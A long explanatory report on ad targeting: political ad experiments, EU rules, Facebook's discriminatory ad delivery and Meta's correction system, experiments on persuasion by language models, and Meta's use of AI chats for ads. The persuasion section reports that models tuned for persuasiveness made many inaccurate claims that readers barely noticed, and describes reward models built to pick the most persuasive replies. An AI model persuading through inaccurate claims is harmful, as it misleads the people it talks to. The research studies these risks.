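Experiments on political advertising give a better idea of what the firm could have achieved. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports tests of 49 ads from the 2016 presidential campaign on 34,000 Americans. Over 29 weeks, the researchers randomly assigned members of a survey panel to watch campaign ads or a car insurance ad, then asked them about the candidates. On average, a campaign ad moved opinion of the candidate it promoted or attacked by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It moved voting intention by 0.7 percentage points,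 which was too small to distinguish from zero.

Democrats, Republicans and independents responded about equally, as did people inside and outside the closely contested states. The small average therefore doesn't hide strong effects on some of these groups, as a believer in targeting would expect it to. The study doesn't directly test the firm's claim, because the researchers did not sort viewers by personality.

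Watching an ad as part of a survey is also different from scrolling past one. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) showed ads more than 1.1 million times during a real election and compared results between randomly chosen voting districts. They again found only a small effect on vote share.

In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) tested the combined effect of the political ads people see during a campaign. They worked with Meta to remove political ads from the feeds of randomly chosen volunteers for the last six weeks of the 2020 presidential race. The study covered 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. Facebook users who kept the ads saw an average of 23 a week.

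Removing the ads had no detectable effect on turnout, opinions of the candidates, political knowledge or polarisation. The estimates were precise enough to rule out an effect on political knowledge of more than 0.043 standard deviations, compared with a gap of 0.67 between people with and without a college degree. For another group of Facebook users, the researchers removed only ads that relied on customer lists, visits to a campaign's website or lookalike audiences, and again found no reliable effect.

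One reason is that campaigns mostly weren't trying to change minds. Allcott and colleagues found that supporters of each party mainly saw their own side's ads, and that 46% of the presidential ads on Facebook asked for donations while 26% tried to persuade. Undecided voters saw fewer political ads than people who had already decided.

The study is also limited because it covers volunteers in the final weeks of a polarised, heavily reported race, when few opinions were left to change. An average may also hide harm to a small targeted group. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (2026) makes this criticism of research on digital campaigns and concludes that ads meant to keep people from voting likely reduce turnout.

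### When a small effect matters

Alexander Coppock said in *Political ads have little persuasive power* (2020), a Yale University release, that such small effects could decide a close election. If a million voters in one state watched an ad that moved 0.7% of them to its candidate, that candidate would gain 7,000 votes. If all of those votes came from the opponent, the margin would change by 14,000, which is more than the roughly 10,700 votes by which Trump won Michigan in 2016.

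This is close to a best case. It treats the 0.7 points as real, although the true effect may be zero. It also assumes that the other side's ads don't cancel out the effect and that an opinion recorded just after viewing lasts until election day, although earlier research found that such effects fade quickly. If matching by personality raised the effect by half, as it seemed to do for the beauty retailer, it would add another 3,500 votes per million viewers, but cosmetics purchases are much easier to influence than votes for president.

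An advertiser can have good reason to buy a technique that hardly changes what people do overall, because what matters to it is the cost of each extra vote or sale. The data from Allcott and colleagues rule out more than 30 net votes for every $1,000 of a party's ads. But an earlier estimate for television was about 6 votes per $1,000, so Facebook ads could be several times better value than television and the experiment would still have shown no effect. They might also pay for themselves through donations alone. Matching ads to personality cut the beauty retailer's advertising cost per purchase from £10.41 to £7.80 for the introverted ads and from £15.93 to £8.32 for the extraverted ones.

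A small average effect is less reassuring when the harm to each affected person is large. Matz and colleagues give the example of casino ads aimed at people whose traits are associated with problem gambling. An extra five customers per 100,000 would barely change the average, but those five might lose their savings.

### Fines, closed access and a European law

The American government fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019 for its part in the affair, a record at the time. Britain fined it £500,000, the maximum under the law that applied when the data were taken. The Federal Trade Commission also ordered Cambridge Analytica to delete the data and any algorithms built from them, a remedy it later used against AI companies.

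Facebook announced in 2014 that it would stop apps from collecting data about users' friends, and it applied the ban to existing apps in 2015, well before the scandal broke. It restricted apps further in 2018. These changes made it much harder for an outside company to copy millions of profiles, but they did little to prevent targeting by personality. Matz and colleagues collected no data about individuals, because they could reach the right audience through Facebook's own advertising tools.

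European Union Regulation 2024/900, which has applied in full since 10 October 2025, requires political ads to carry a label and a notice of who paid for them, how much, and whether they were targeted. Advertisers may target political ads online only with data collected from the people being targeted, and only if those people explicitly consented to its use for political advertising. The regulation also bans targeting these ads through profiling based on special category data, such as religion or political opinion, which would rule out much of the service Cambridge Analytica advertised.

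Disclosure may not be enough to protect people. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025) describes a test of pop-up warnings that appeared when a political message fitted someone's personality suspiciously well. The matched messages remained more persuasive despite the warnings. People can know they are being targeted and still be influenced, so the ban on certain data is probably a stronger protection than the label.

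Google and Meta stopped selling political ads in the EU before the rules took full effect, complaining that the requirements were unclear or unworkable. This ended paid political targeting on their services there, but it also deprived small parties and campaign groups of a cheap way to reach voters. Politicians can still post for free, and the platforms' algorithms still determine who sees the posts.

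The regulation probably does not cover a chatbot that produces arguments for a candidate when nobody has paid for them. It defines political advertising as a message "normally provided for remuneration or through in-house activities" or as part of a political advertising campaign. The message must also come from or on behalf of a political actor, or be both likely and designed to influence a vote or a law. A party that built its own chatbot to win over voters could therefore well be covered, even without payment. But a general-purpose chatbot that leans towards one side because of its training data has no sponsor or campaign behind it. To apply the law to it, a regulator would have to show that its maker designed those answers to influence voters.

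## Facebook's delivery algorithm and housing discrimination

An advertising system can discriminate even when no advertiser asks it to. In 2019, researchers bought job and housing ads on Facebook with the same budget and target audience, and found that the delivery algorithm showed different ads to very different mixes of men and women and of Black and white users. The US government later sued over this kind of result. In a 2022 settlement, Facebook's owner, Meta, agreed to measure who actually saw its housing ads and to correct the imbalance.

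### How the algorithm chooses within an audience

An advertiser who wants to reach every adult in North Carolina can rarely afford to, so Facebook picks some of them through an auction like the shoe shop's. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula for an ad's score:

Total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

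The estimated action rate works like the predicted click rate but can cover other responses, such as a purchase. The advertiser usually sets only a budget, and Facebook bids on its behalf. Facebook bases the prediction on how similar people responded to similar ads. If women have rarely clicked on ads for forestry jobs, Facebook will predict a lower rate even for a woman who wants such a job, and the ad is more likely to go to a man. She doesn't find out she missed it, and the employer may not notice either.

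Prices can also skew an audience. Earlier researchers had suggested that women cost more to reach because they click more often and advertisers compete for them. Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, tested this by running the same ad with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up over 55% of the audience at very low budgets and under 45% at high ones. A small employer's ad could therefore reach a lower proportion of women because the employer had less to spend.

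### Same settings, different audiences

In other tests, Ali and colleagues kept the budget the same and changed only the content of the ads. A bodybuilding ad reached an audience that was over 75% male, and a cosmetics ad reached one that was over 90% female, although neither was targeted by sex. With a blank picture and no text, the ads reached audiences that were 48% and 40% male, respectively. Adding text or a headline made little difference, but adding the picture restored the full gap.

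Men's clicks on the bodybuilding ad do not seem to explain the gap, which was there from the start, before many people had seen the ads. When the researchers swapped the pictures after six and a half hours, the audiences reversed within an hour, with no significant change in how often men and women clicked.

The researchers then made five stereotypically masculine pictures and five stereotypically feminine ones 98% transparent, so that users saw a white square but the file still contained the picture. Among all American users, the audience was about 60% men for the masculine pictures and about 45% men for the feminine ones, whether or not the pictures were visible. Users could not have responded to the content of a picture they couldn't see, so Facebook's software was almost certainly classifying the images and choosing the audience accordingly.

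Facebook reports the sex of an ad's audience but not its race. To estimate race, the researchers uploaded public voter records for white voters from some parts of North Carolina and Black voters from others. They then used Facebook's report of where it had shown an ad to infer which group had seen it.

The researchers advertised eleven types of job, each with five different pictures. Ads for lumber jobs reached audiences that were over 90% male and over 70% white, while the audiences for janitor ads were over 65% female and over 75% Black. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 85% women for supermarket cashier ads and 75% Black for taxi driver ads. The audiences for housing ads varied little by sex but a lot by race. White users made up an estimated 27% of the audience for luxury rentals and 49% for cheap houses for sale.

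The evidence of skew is the large differences between ads that ran at the same time for the same audience. A figure like 27% means little by itself, because Facebook may have matched more of the Black voters to accounts. The study can't show how often real employers' and landlords' ads are skewed, since the researchers wrote the ads themselves. They also didn't claim that every skew is wrong. Few people lose much by not seeing a cosmetics ad, but American law protects equal access to jobs and housing.

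### From the housing charge to the settlement

The Fair Housing Act bans housing discrimination, including in advertising, by race, sex, religion and several other traits. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica showed that it could buy housing ads on Facebook that excluded people by "ethnic affinity". Facebook removed some of these options. In March 2019 it settled several lawsuits by agreeing to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit ads by age, gender or ZIP code.

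These limits did not address delivery, and Ali and colleagues warned that they could make delivery matter more, because a broader audience gives the algorithm more people to choose from. Their results with transparent pictures support this, since the gap between the masculine and feminine versions was about four percentage points in a limited audience and about fifteen among all American users.

Later in March 2019, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) charged Facebook with housing discrimination. HUD argued that Facebook's own grouping of users worked "just like an advertiser who intentionally targets or excludes users" by a protected trait, as quoted by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz. Facebook responded that HUD had no evidence that Facebook's delivery system discriminated. Ali and colleagues published their results within days.

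Facebook chose to have the charge heard in federal court, so HUD passed the case to the Justice Department, according to RTTNews' *Meta, US Dept. Of Justice Reach Settlement Over Discriminating Housing Ads*. In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta and announced a settlement on the same day. Meta agreed to stop using a lookalike-audience tool for housing ads, to offer no housing ad targeting options directly related to protected traits, and to build a system to correct ad delivery. The penalty was $115,054, the most the act allowed, according to the Justice Department's summary. That was a trivial sum for Meta, so the settlement mattered mainly for the changes it required.

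### How the correction works

Meta launched the Variance Reduction System for housing ads in January 2023 and extended it voluntarily to job and credit ads later that year, as its civil rights executive Austin (2023), in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*, announced. It works in four steps:

1. Meta identifies the eligible audience, meaning users who fit the advertiser's criteria and have seen any ad on its services in the past 30 days. It then estimates what share of all the ads shown to these people went to each group.
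2. Once the housing ad is running, Meta measures what share of its showings went to each group. It knows users' sex from their profiles and estimates race from surname and ZIP code, adding statistical noise to protect privacy.
3. It adds up the differences between the two sets of shares and halves the total. The result, which Meta calls variance, is the share of showings that would have to move to other groups for the two sets to match.
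4. A machine-learning model raises or lowers the ad's bids in later auctions to reduce the variance.

Suppose the audience eligible to see a housing ad is 50% white, 25% Black, 15% Hispanic and 10% other, but the ad's impressions split 62%, 17%, 12% and 9%. The differences are 12, 8, 3 and 1 points, and the variance is half their total, or 12%. Showing the ad to the next viewer would help close the gap. Leaving aside the quality score, a $4 bid and a 1% predicted click rate give the ad a score of 0.04, which loses to a rival's 0.05. If the system raises the bid by 30%, the score becomes 0.052 and the housing ad wins.

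The model that adjusts the bids receives a numerical summary of each user but not their race or sex. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that if the system succeeds, the outcome is the same as if Meta had used those traits directly.

### Checking the results

The settlement allowed some ads to remain unbalanced. It set targets for the proportion of housing ads that had to stay within a variance of 10% or 5%. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) compares these targets with Meta's results from January to April 2024. For ads with more than 1,000 showings, they were:

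| Variance | Ads required to comply | Ads that complied |
|---|---|---|
| By sex, 10% or less | 91.7% | 95.5% |
| By sex, 5% or less | 84.5% | 87.5% |
| By estimated race, 10% or less | 81.0% | 82.9% |
| By estimated race, 5% or less | 61.0% | 64.3% |

Meta proposed and paid the outside reviewer, a consulting firm called Guidehouse, with the Justice Department's consent. Every four months, Guidehouse recalculated Meta's results from totals that Meta supplied, and it tested the method on artificial data. It found faults, including audience samples that were too small in early January 2024, but concluded that Meta would have met the targets anyway. Guidehouse placed no ads of its own, so it could do little to check who had seen the ads that Meta delivered.

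Imana and colleagues tested the correction on 36 pairs of ads, switching it on for one ad in each pair by labelling ads for other things, such as golf and hair products, as housing ads. In all 18 pairs used to measure variance by race, the variance was above 10% without the correction and below 10% with it. In 15 of those pairs, the correction brought it below 5%. Variance by sex was already low in most pairs.

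The researchers couldn't see Meta's eligible shares, so they used the average audience of the corrected ads as their baseline. This may make the corrected ads look closer to the target than they were. Still, the correction probably had some effect, because it brought the audiences of the golf and hair product ads much closer together.

The correction did much less for ads that the settlement did not cover. Without it, the hair-product ad reached an audience that was 60% to 65% Black. Labelling the ad as housing reduced this to about 43%, but labelling it as a job or credit ad reduced it only to between 55% and 60%. Ads for other opportunities, including education, had no such correction. Imana and colleagues cite *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) as evidence that delivery of education ads can be biased too.

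On average, corrected ads also reached 9.8% fewer people and cost 12% more per thousand people reached. In four of six comparisons using the hair-product ad, both groups saw less of it. Imana and colleagues call this levelling down, because it makes access more equal without giving anyone more of it. Six comparisons with one ad are too few to show how common this is. But the researchers also tested splitting the ad's budget, which reached more people in every group at a lower cost, so the loss was avoidable.

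Even full compliance with the settlement could have left large inequalities. The settlement counted showings rather than people, so an ad shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would have registered no variance by sex. It also gave small and large ads equal weight. In a sample of political ads, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all showings. If housing ads follow a similar pattern, Meta could have met the race target while leaving most showings uncorrected. Imana and colleagues don't claim that this happened, but they recommend separate targets for ads of different sizes.

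Court oversight was due to last until 27 June 2026, according to the Justice Department. On 9 July, Meta's terms still required advertisers to label housing ads and use restricted targeting, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms. In mid-July, Meta's page about the correction system still had no update on the end of the settlement. Neither source shows whether Meta still corrects delivery. The weaker results for job and credit ads are a reason to doubt that voluntary correction would meet the same standard.

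### When the system also writes the ad

Ali and colleagues had to change their pictures by hand, but advertising platforms now automate much of this work. In Google's Performance Max, an advertiser supplies a goal, a budget and some text and images, and the platform handles bidding and delivery, as Qiu and Mei (2026) explain in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*. Performance Max and Meta's Advantage+ tools can also use generative models to produce new text and images. The platform A/B tests different versions of the ad and more often shows the ones that get more clicks or sales.

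Advertisers have less control over the result. *Meta removes option to exclude ad placements* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that in August 2026 Meta stopped letting advertisers exclude particular apps from a campaign. In November, *Meta's AI ads included unapproved discounts* (Hutchinson, 2026) described reports that Meta's AI tools had offered customers discounts even when advertisers had turned promotions off. Yet Meta's terms from 30 October make advertisers solely responsible for its AI's edits, according to *Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk* (Rijo, 2026).

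If a picture alone can change who sees an ad, different generated versions will probably reach different audiences. Suppose a model writes two ads for the same block of flats, one about its luxury kitchens and the other about its low deposit. The platform shows each ad 1,000 times, the first to an audience that is 80% white and the second to one that is 20% white. If half the eligible audience is white, the campaign as a whole has no variance by race, but each version has a variance of 30%, and white and Black users have mostly seen different ads. Meta has also begun letting outside platforms tailor parts of a campaign by age and gender, as Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta offers creative ad targeting for specific audiences*, although its older rules bar such targeting for housing.

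The settlement's most useful idea for these systems is to check results instead of settings, but auditors would have to check each version as well as the whole campaign. They would also need a different minimum size, because the targets applied only to ads with at least 300 showings, and a campaign with 30,000 showings spread evenly over 200 versions would give each version only 150. Auditors could group versions that make similar offers and measure the audience for each group.

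Adjusting bids would be less useful, because it changes who sees a message but not its content. To test the wording, auditors could adapt the paired-ad method by giving the system two profiles that differ in one trait and comparing what it writes. Prices, discounts and conditions would be easy to compare. Tone and emotional pressure would be harder to judge, because auditors would have no baseline for how an ad for a flat should sound, comparable to the eligible audience they use to judge delivery.

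Discrimination is even harder to detect in a chatbot's messages, since only one person may see each one. Researchers have audited who sees ads in ChatGPT, but auditing what a chatbot writes would require many test conversations that differ in only one detail about the user. Restricting advertisers' targeting options would help little if the model could infer the same traits from the conversation.

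The settlement made Meta responsible for correcting ad delivery because Meta controlled it. The same reasoning applies to AI-generated ads. An advertiser may never see every version the system writes, but the platform can record which version it showed each person, and an auditor would need those records.

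## Experiments on persuasion tailored by language models

Cambridge Analytica promised its clients messages tailored to each voter's personality, but people had to write those messages, so a campaign could afford only a few versions. A language model can write a different version for every voter at almost no cost. Experiments published since 2024 show that language models are good at changing people's minds, but that giving them personal data makes them only slightly more persuasive.

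A chatbot may persuade someone by tailoring its message to their profile, by writing a message that works on most people, or by answering objections as they come up in a live conversation. Only tailoring requires a stored profile, so researchers have to separate its effect from the others to measure how much the data contribute.

### Early results that disagreed

In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), Matz, Teeny and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-3 and ChatGPT write ads and political appeals, using prompts as simple as "Write an iPhone ad for someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic". Across studies with a total of 1,788 participants, people tended to prefer messages written for their own traits, and the effect was statistically significant in 20 of 33 tests. It appeared fairly reliably for openness and extraversion but never for agreeableness.

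Most of those tests compared messages written for different personalities, but the last study compared tailored ads with generic ones. The researchers knew the personalities of 297 people from earlier surveys and had ChatGPT tailor two ads to each person, one for a weekend in Rome and one for Nike trainers. People whose first Rome ad was tailored said they would pay $117 more for the trip than people whose first Rome ad was generic. Tailoring made no reliable difference for the trainers, and nobody actually bought anything.

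*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found no such gain from tailoring political messages. GPT-4, a stronger model, wrote 200-word messages on four issues. Some participants read a message tailored to up to nine facts about them, such as their age, education and politics. Others read one tailored to the wrong facts, or one written for everyone.

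| Message | Average shift in opinion |
|---|---|
| Fitted to the reader | 4.83 percentage points |
| Fitted to the wrong facts | 3.12 percentage points |
| Written for everyone | 6.20 percentage points |

Tailored messages scored 1.71 points higher than mismatched ones and 1.37 points lower than the message written for everyone, though neither difference was statistically significant. Together, these results show how the choice of comparison can determine whether tailoring looks effective. The 2017 Facebook experiments had the same weakness, because they mostly compared ads written for opposite personalities.

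The two teams also measured different things. Matz and her co-authors mostly asked people how persuasive they found an ad, while Hackenburg and Margetts asked what people thought about the issue. A message can score well on one measure and badly on the other. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites experiments in which changing a chatbot's emotional language or personality changed people's trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on what they gave to charity.

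Hackenburg and Margetts left open the possibility that tailoring can work. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they pointed out that they had tested only one model and one way of prompting it. They had also suggested that GPT-4 might reduce a group, such as Democrats, to its most common opinion and so write messages that felt like stereotypes. But in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), Argyle, Busby and colleagues similarly found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than generic ones.

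### Debates with and without personal data

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, assigned 900 people to argue for or against a proposition, such as that students should wear uniforms, in live, timed rounds of about ten minutes. The opponent was either another participant or GPT-4. Half the opponents were given the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

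The researchers then estimated the odds that a person would end up agreeing more with the opponent's side. The baseline was a human opponent who had no personal data about the person.

| Opponent | Change in odds | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | No |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | No |
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | Yes |

The 81.2% figure combines the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4 and the effect of giving GPT-4 the data. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the data isolates the second effect. The ratio between the two is 1.812 ÷ 1.219, or about 1.49, so the data raised the odds by roughly 49%.

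The original article reported this gain as statistically significant. In *Author Correction* (2026), the researchers fixed a calculation error and withdrew that claim. The corrected range runs from a 2.9% fall in the odds to a 127.6% rise, so the experiment is consistent with both no gain and a very large one. A month later, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) still gave 81.2% as the gain from personal data.

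The design may also have made the data look more useful than they would be in an ordinary chat, because the researchers told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage. Later experiments suggest that chatbots change opinions mainly by supplying a lot of information, which GPT-4 had little room to do.

### The gain from data beside the gain from training

The best evidence comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a much larger test in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with 19 language models. The researchers came from the UK government's AI Security Institute and several universities. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people whom no AI had tried to persuade.

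The researchers tried several ways of making the models more persuasive. One was to change the post-training, the stage after a language model has learned from text, when further training shapes how it answers people. They also built a reward model, a second AI model trained on earlier conversations to predict which reply would change someone's mind most. At each turn the chatbot produced at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model picked one.

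| What changed | Average gain, in points | Multiple of the gain from personal data |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data about the user | 0.43 | 1 |
| Reward model, on companies' finished models | 0.63 | 1.5 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.59 | 3.7 |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence | 2.29 | 5.3 |
| Reward model, on open models | 2.32 | 5.4 |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.94 to 3.60 | 6.8 to 8.4 |
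| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 | 8.1 |

An average conversation moved people by 9.4 points, so a gain of 0.43 points makes the effect about 5% larger. The researchers tried giving the data to the model in its prompt, in its training and through the reward model, and no method added more than one point.

The two versions of GPT-4o were the same size and, as far as the researchers knew, differed only in their post-training. The researchers could not see what OpenAI had changed, so the comparison shows that post-training can matter a great deal, but not which part of it mattered. When they controlled the training, their reward model helped open models, which anyone can download and modify, much more than it helped models that companies had already trained extensively. For the extensively trained models, the gain was only slightly larger than the gain from personal data.

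The profiles were also limited to the person's starting opinion, a written explanation of it and, in some versions, nine further facts such as age, gender and party. An advertiser's profile can hold years of purchases and searches, and the experiments don't show how persuasive a chatbot could be with that data. But Hackenburg and Margetts found that a message tailored to nine facts was no more persuasive than one tailored to a single fact, so more data of the same kind would probably not help much.

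Even without a profile, the model could learn about people from what they typed. The 0.43 points therefore measure only what stored data add to a conversation, which is less than the total effect of knowing about the person.

### More claims, less accuracy

Models were more persuasive when prompted to use facts and evidence than when prompted to tell stories or appeal to the listener's moral values. In general, the more checkable claims a model made, the more it changed people's opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI system to check 466,769 of these claims and rated 81% as accurate. The system's ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

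The changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation under the facts-and-evidence prompt, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts, but the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. Overall, it was about 12.5 points less accurate than the older version. In the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate.

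The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." More likely, a model pushed to supply more claims makes more mistakes.

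Quantity also seems to explain why chatbots persuade better than people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with elite competitive debaters, who had researched the issues in advance and could win up to £1,000. The AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to a debater's speed and reply length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

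Participants were poor judges of accuracy. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with whether they felt their partner had lied or made things up.

If a third of a chatbot's factual claims are false, the listener has been misled, though perhaps nobody intended it. If nobody did, the company would not have manipulated the listener under Susser and colleagues' definition, but it would have under Zardiashvili's if it had trained the model to persuade and never checked whether the model's claims were true.

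Prompting a model to use more information does not always make it more persuasive. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) used the same facts-and-evidence prompt in a survey of 12,988 Americans. The prompt slightly increased the persuasive effect of three models but cut GPT-4.1's from 17.1 percentage points to 12.7. A company that wants a persuasive chatbot would have to test its own model, much as advertisers test their ads.

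### Product ads and small donations

Tailoring might work better for products than for political opinions, which people often already have reasons for. Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, showed 400 Americans one-line ads for a phone, written by people or by GPT-3.5 for readers high in openness or neuroticism. When participants saw all four ads together, they chose the AI's 51.1% of the time, effectively a tie. People high in openness rated the AI's openness ad 4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.71 from everyone else, but matching an ad to neuroticism brought no gain.

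In a second experiment, 800 people chose between complete ads made by humans and by AI, none tailored to personality. They preferred the AI ads 59.1% of the time. Together, the two experiments don't show that AI does better without tailoring, because the second used much newer models, varied the pictures as well as the words, and let a researcher pick which AI ad to show. Neither experiment compared a tailored ad with a generic one, and both recorded what people said they liked rather than what they bought.

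Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, made that comparison with real money. In two experiments, with 658 and 642 Americans, participants read posts for six cancer charities and divided a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 or a human had written each post, either for a general audience, for the reader's own group (defined by age, sex, politics and religiosity) or for a different group.

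Tailored posts raised no more than generic ones in the first experiment. In the second, tailored posts received 13.7% of the bonus and generic posts 11.1%, a difference of about a quarter of a cent. Better AI writing can't explain the change, because both experiments used the same GPT-4.5 posts. The human writers had academic training in behavioural science in the first experiment and were ordinary Americans writing for their own group in the second, but the results don't show that the gain came from their posts. In both experiments, readers found GPT-4.5's tailored posts no more persuasive than its generic ones, and the mismatched ones less persuasive.

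Profiles built from data brokers' labels or Facebook likes are often wrong, so the penalty for a mismatch matters. If a campaign tailors every message to such profiles, the mismatched messages could cancel much of the benefit of tailoring.

### From opinions to actions

Some experiments more closely resemble a real campaign. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which chatbots tried to persuade British adults to sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses, on topics such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, these conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

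Across models and prompts, the researchers found no correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing. Prompting a model to give information about the issue was among the most effective strategies for changing opinions, but it raised signing by only 16.2 points, the least of eight strategies. A prompt that combined all of them raised it by 23.7 points.

The main reason not to treat the 0.43-point figure as final is that it measures opinions, and personal data could matter more, or less, for what people do. The charity posts are the most direct evidence on behavior in this section, but they are inconclusive.

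AI also raised more money than professional canvassers. In the experiments on expert persuaders, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had fundraised for the charity for seven years, but in this experiment they had to work by text.

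The evidence on elections covers only what people say they will do. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, had chatbots argue for a leading candidate before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The conversations shifted preferences more than video ads typically do. But the participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautioned that the effect might not carry over to real political settings. Outside a study, voters aren't paid to discuss politics with a chatbot for ten minutes and can leave the conversation at any time.

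### How long the effects last

Much of the effect fades over time. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of the shift in opinion remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants in their expert comparison again in September 2026, five to ten months after most of the policy conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

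Even so, a 1.9-point effect after one conversation of about 14 minutes is notable. A chatbot that someone uses every day has many chances to renew the effect, but these experiments did not test repeated persuasion.

### Whether disclosure helps

Telling people that they are dealing with AI seems to offer little protection. About three in four people who debated GPT-4 correctly guessed that it was an AI, yet it was still persuasive. When Matz and her co-authors told participants that an AI had written the ads, and even that it had fitted the ads to particular personalities, the benefit of matching did not change significantly. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (2026), nearly 95% of people who saw an AI label believed it, but their opinions moved about as much as those of people who thought a human had written the message.

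Warning people about the speaker's motives may work better than telling them that a machine wrote the message, which doesn't reveal what the machine's owner wants. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) reports that ChatGPT was less able to correct misconceptions about economics when people believed it was politically biased. This fits the idea that people discount a sales pitch once they recognise it.

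### What limits on personal data would change

If a law stopped campaigns from giving chatbots any stored data about voters, the 2025 experiments suggest that the average effect of a conversation would fall by less than half a point, and that a campaign could gain several times that much by changing the prompt or choosing a different model. The European restrictions on data in political advertising would therefore do little by themselves to make a chatbot less persuasive.

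Restrictions on personal data could still limit whom a campaign reaches. These experiments assigned people to messages at random, so they tested the wording and not the choice of audience. In the petition study, the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. A campaign could therefore benefit greatly from using personal data to identify sympathisers, even if it sent them all the same message.

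Safeguards aimed at persuasion itself would have to cover how companies train and instruct their models. In Chen, Kalla and Le's first experiment, no chatbot refused to argue the side that the researchers assigned. Companies could refuse such requests or test new models for persuasiveness and accuracy before release, but this would not stop someone who downloads an open model. The reward model raised the persuasive effect of a small version of Meta's Llama from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o.

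Limiting the length and speed of an AI's messages would reduce its persuasiveness much more than limiting its use of personal data. Holding the AI to a debater's pace cut its persuasive effect by 4.2 points, about ten times what personal data added in the 2025 experiments. Few people would want a chatbot that takes 90 seconds to write 50 words, so such a limit makes more sense for campaign chatbots than for general assistants.

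## Meta's use of AI conversations to target advertising

A company can also use what people tell a chatbot to choose the ordinary ads it shows them elsewhere. Meta has done this in most of the world since 16 December 2025, so a conversation with its assistant, Meta AI, can affect which ads a person sees on Facebook and Instagram. Meta left out the European Union, Britain and South Korea, which makes it possible to compare one product under different laws.

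### From a chat to an ad

Meta (2025) announced on 1 October 2025 that it would use typed and spoken conversations with its AI features to choose which content and ads people see. It began notifying users six days later. More than a billion people were using Meta AI each month. In Meta's example, someone who chats about hiking might start to see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails and ads for hiking boots, as if they had liked a page about hiking.

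In The Star's *Meta to use AI chats to personalize content and ads from December* (2025), Meta's privacy policy manager Christy Harris called conversations "another piece of the input" for choosing posts and ads. According to PPC Land (2026), Meta's ad system assembles the available ads, gathers signals about the user, predicts how the user will respond to each ad, and then scores the ads. Chats are presumably among the signals gathered in the second step. As in the shoe shop's auction, a chat about trails could then help a boot company win without bidding more or needing to see the conversation.

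*Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) reports that Facebook's revised privacy policy covers prompts, replies, requested actions and feedback, as well as what other people tell the AI about a user. Someone who has never opened Meta AI could therefore appear in its records because a friend asked it for advice about them.

Meta excluded conversations from before 16 December from ad targeting, Fortune (2025) reported. A chat with Meta AI on WhatsApp affects ads on Meta's other apps only if the user has linked the accounts in Meta's Accounts Center. Meta does not use encrypted conversations between people on WhatsApp and Messenger to target ads, according to EMARKETER, a market research firm. Meta also said at the time that it would not put ads inside AI chats, Roytburg (2025) reported.

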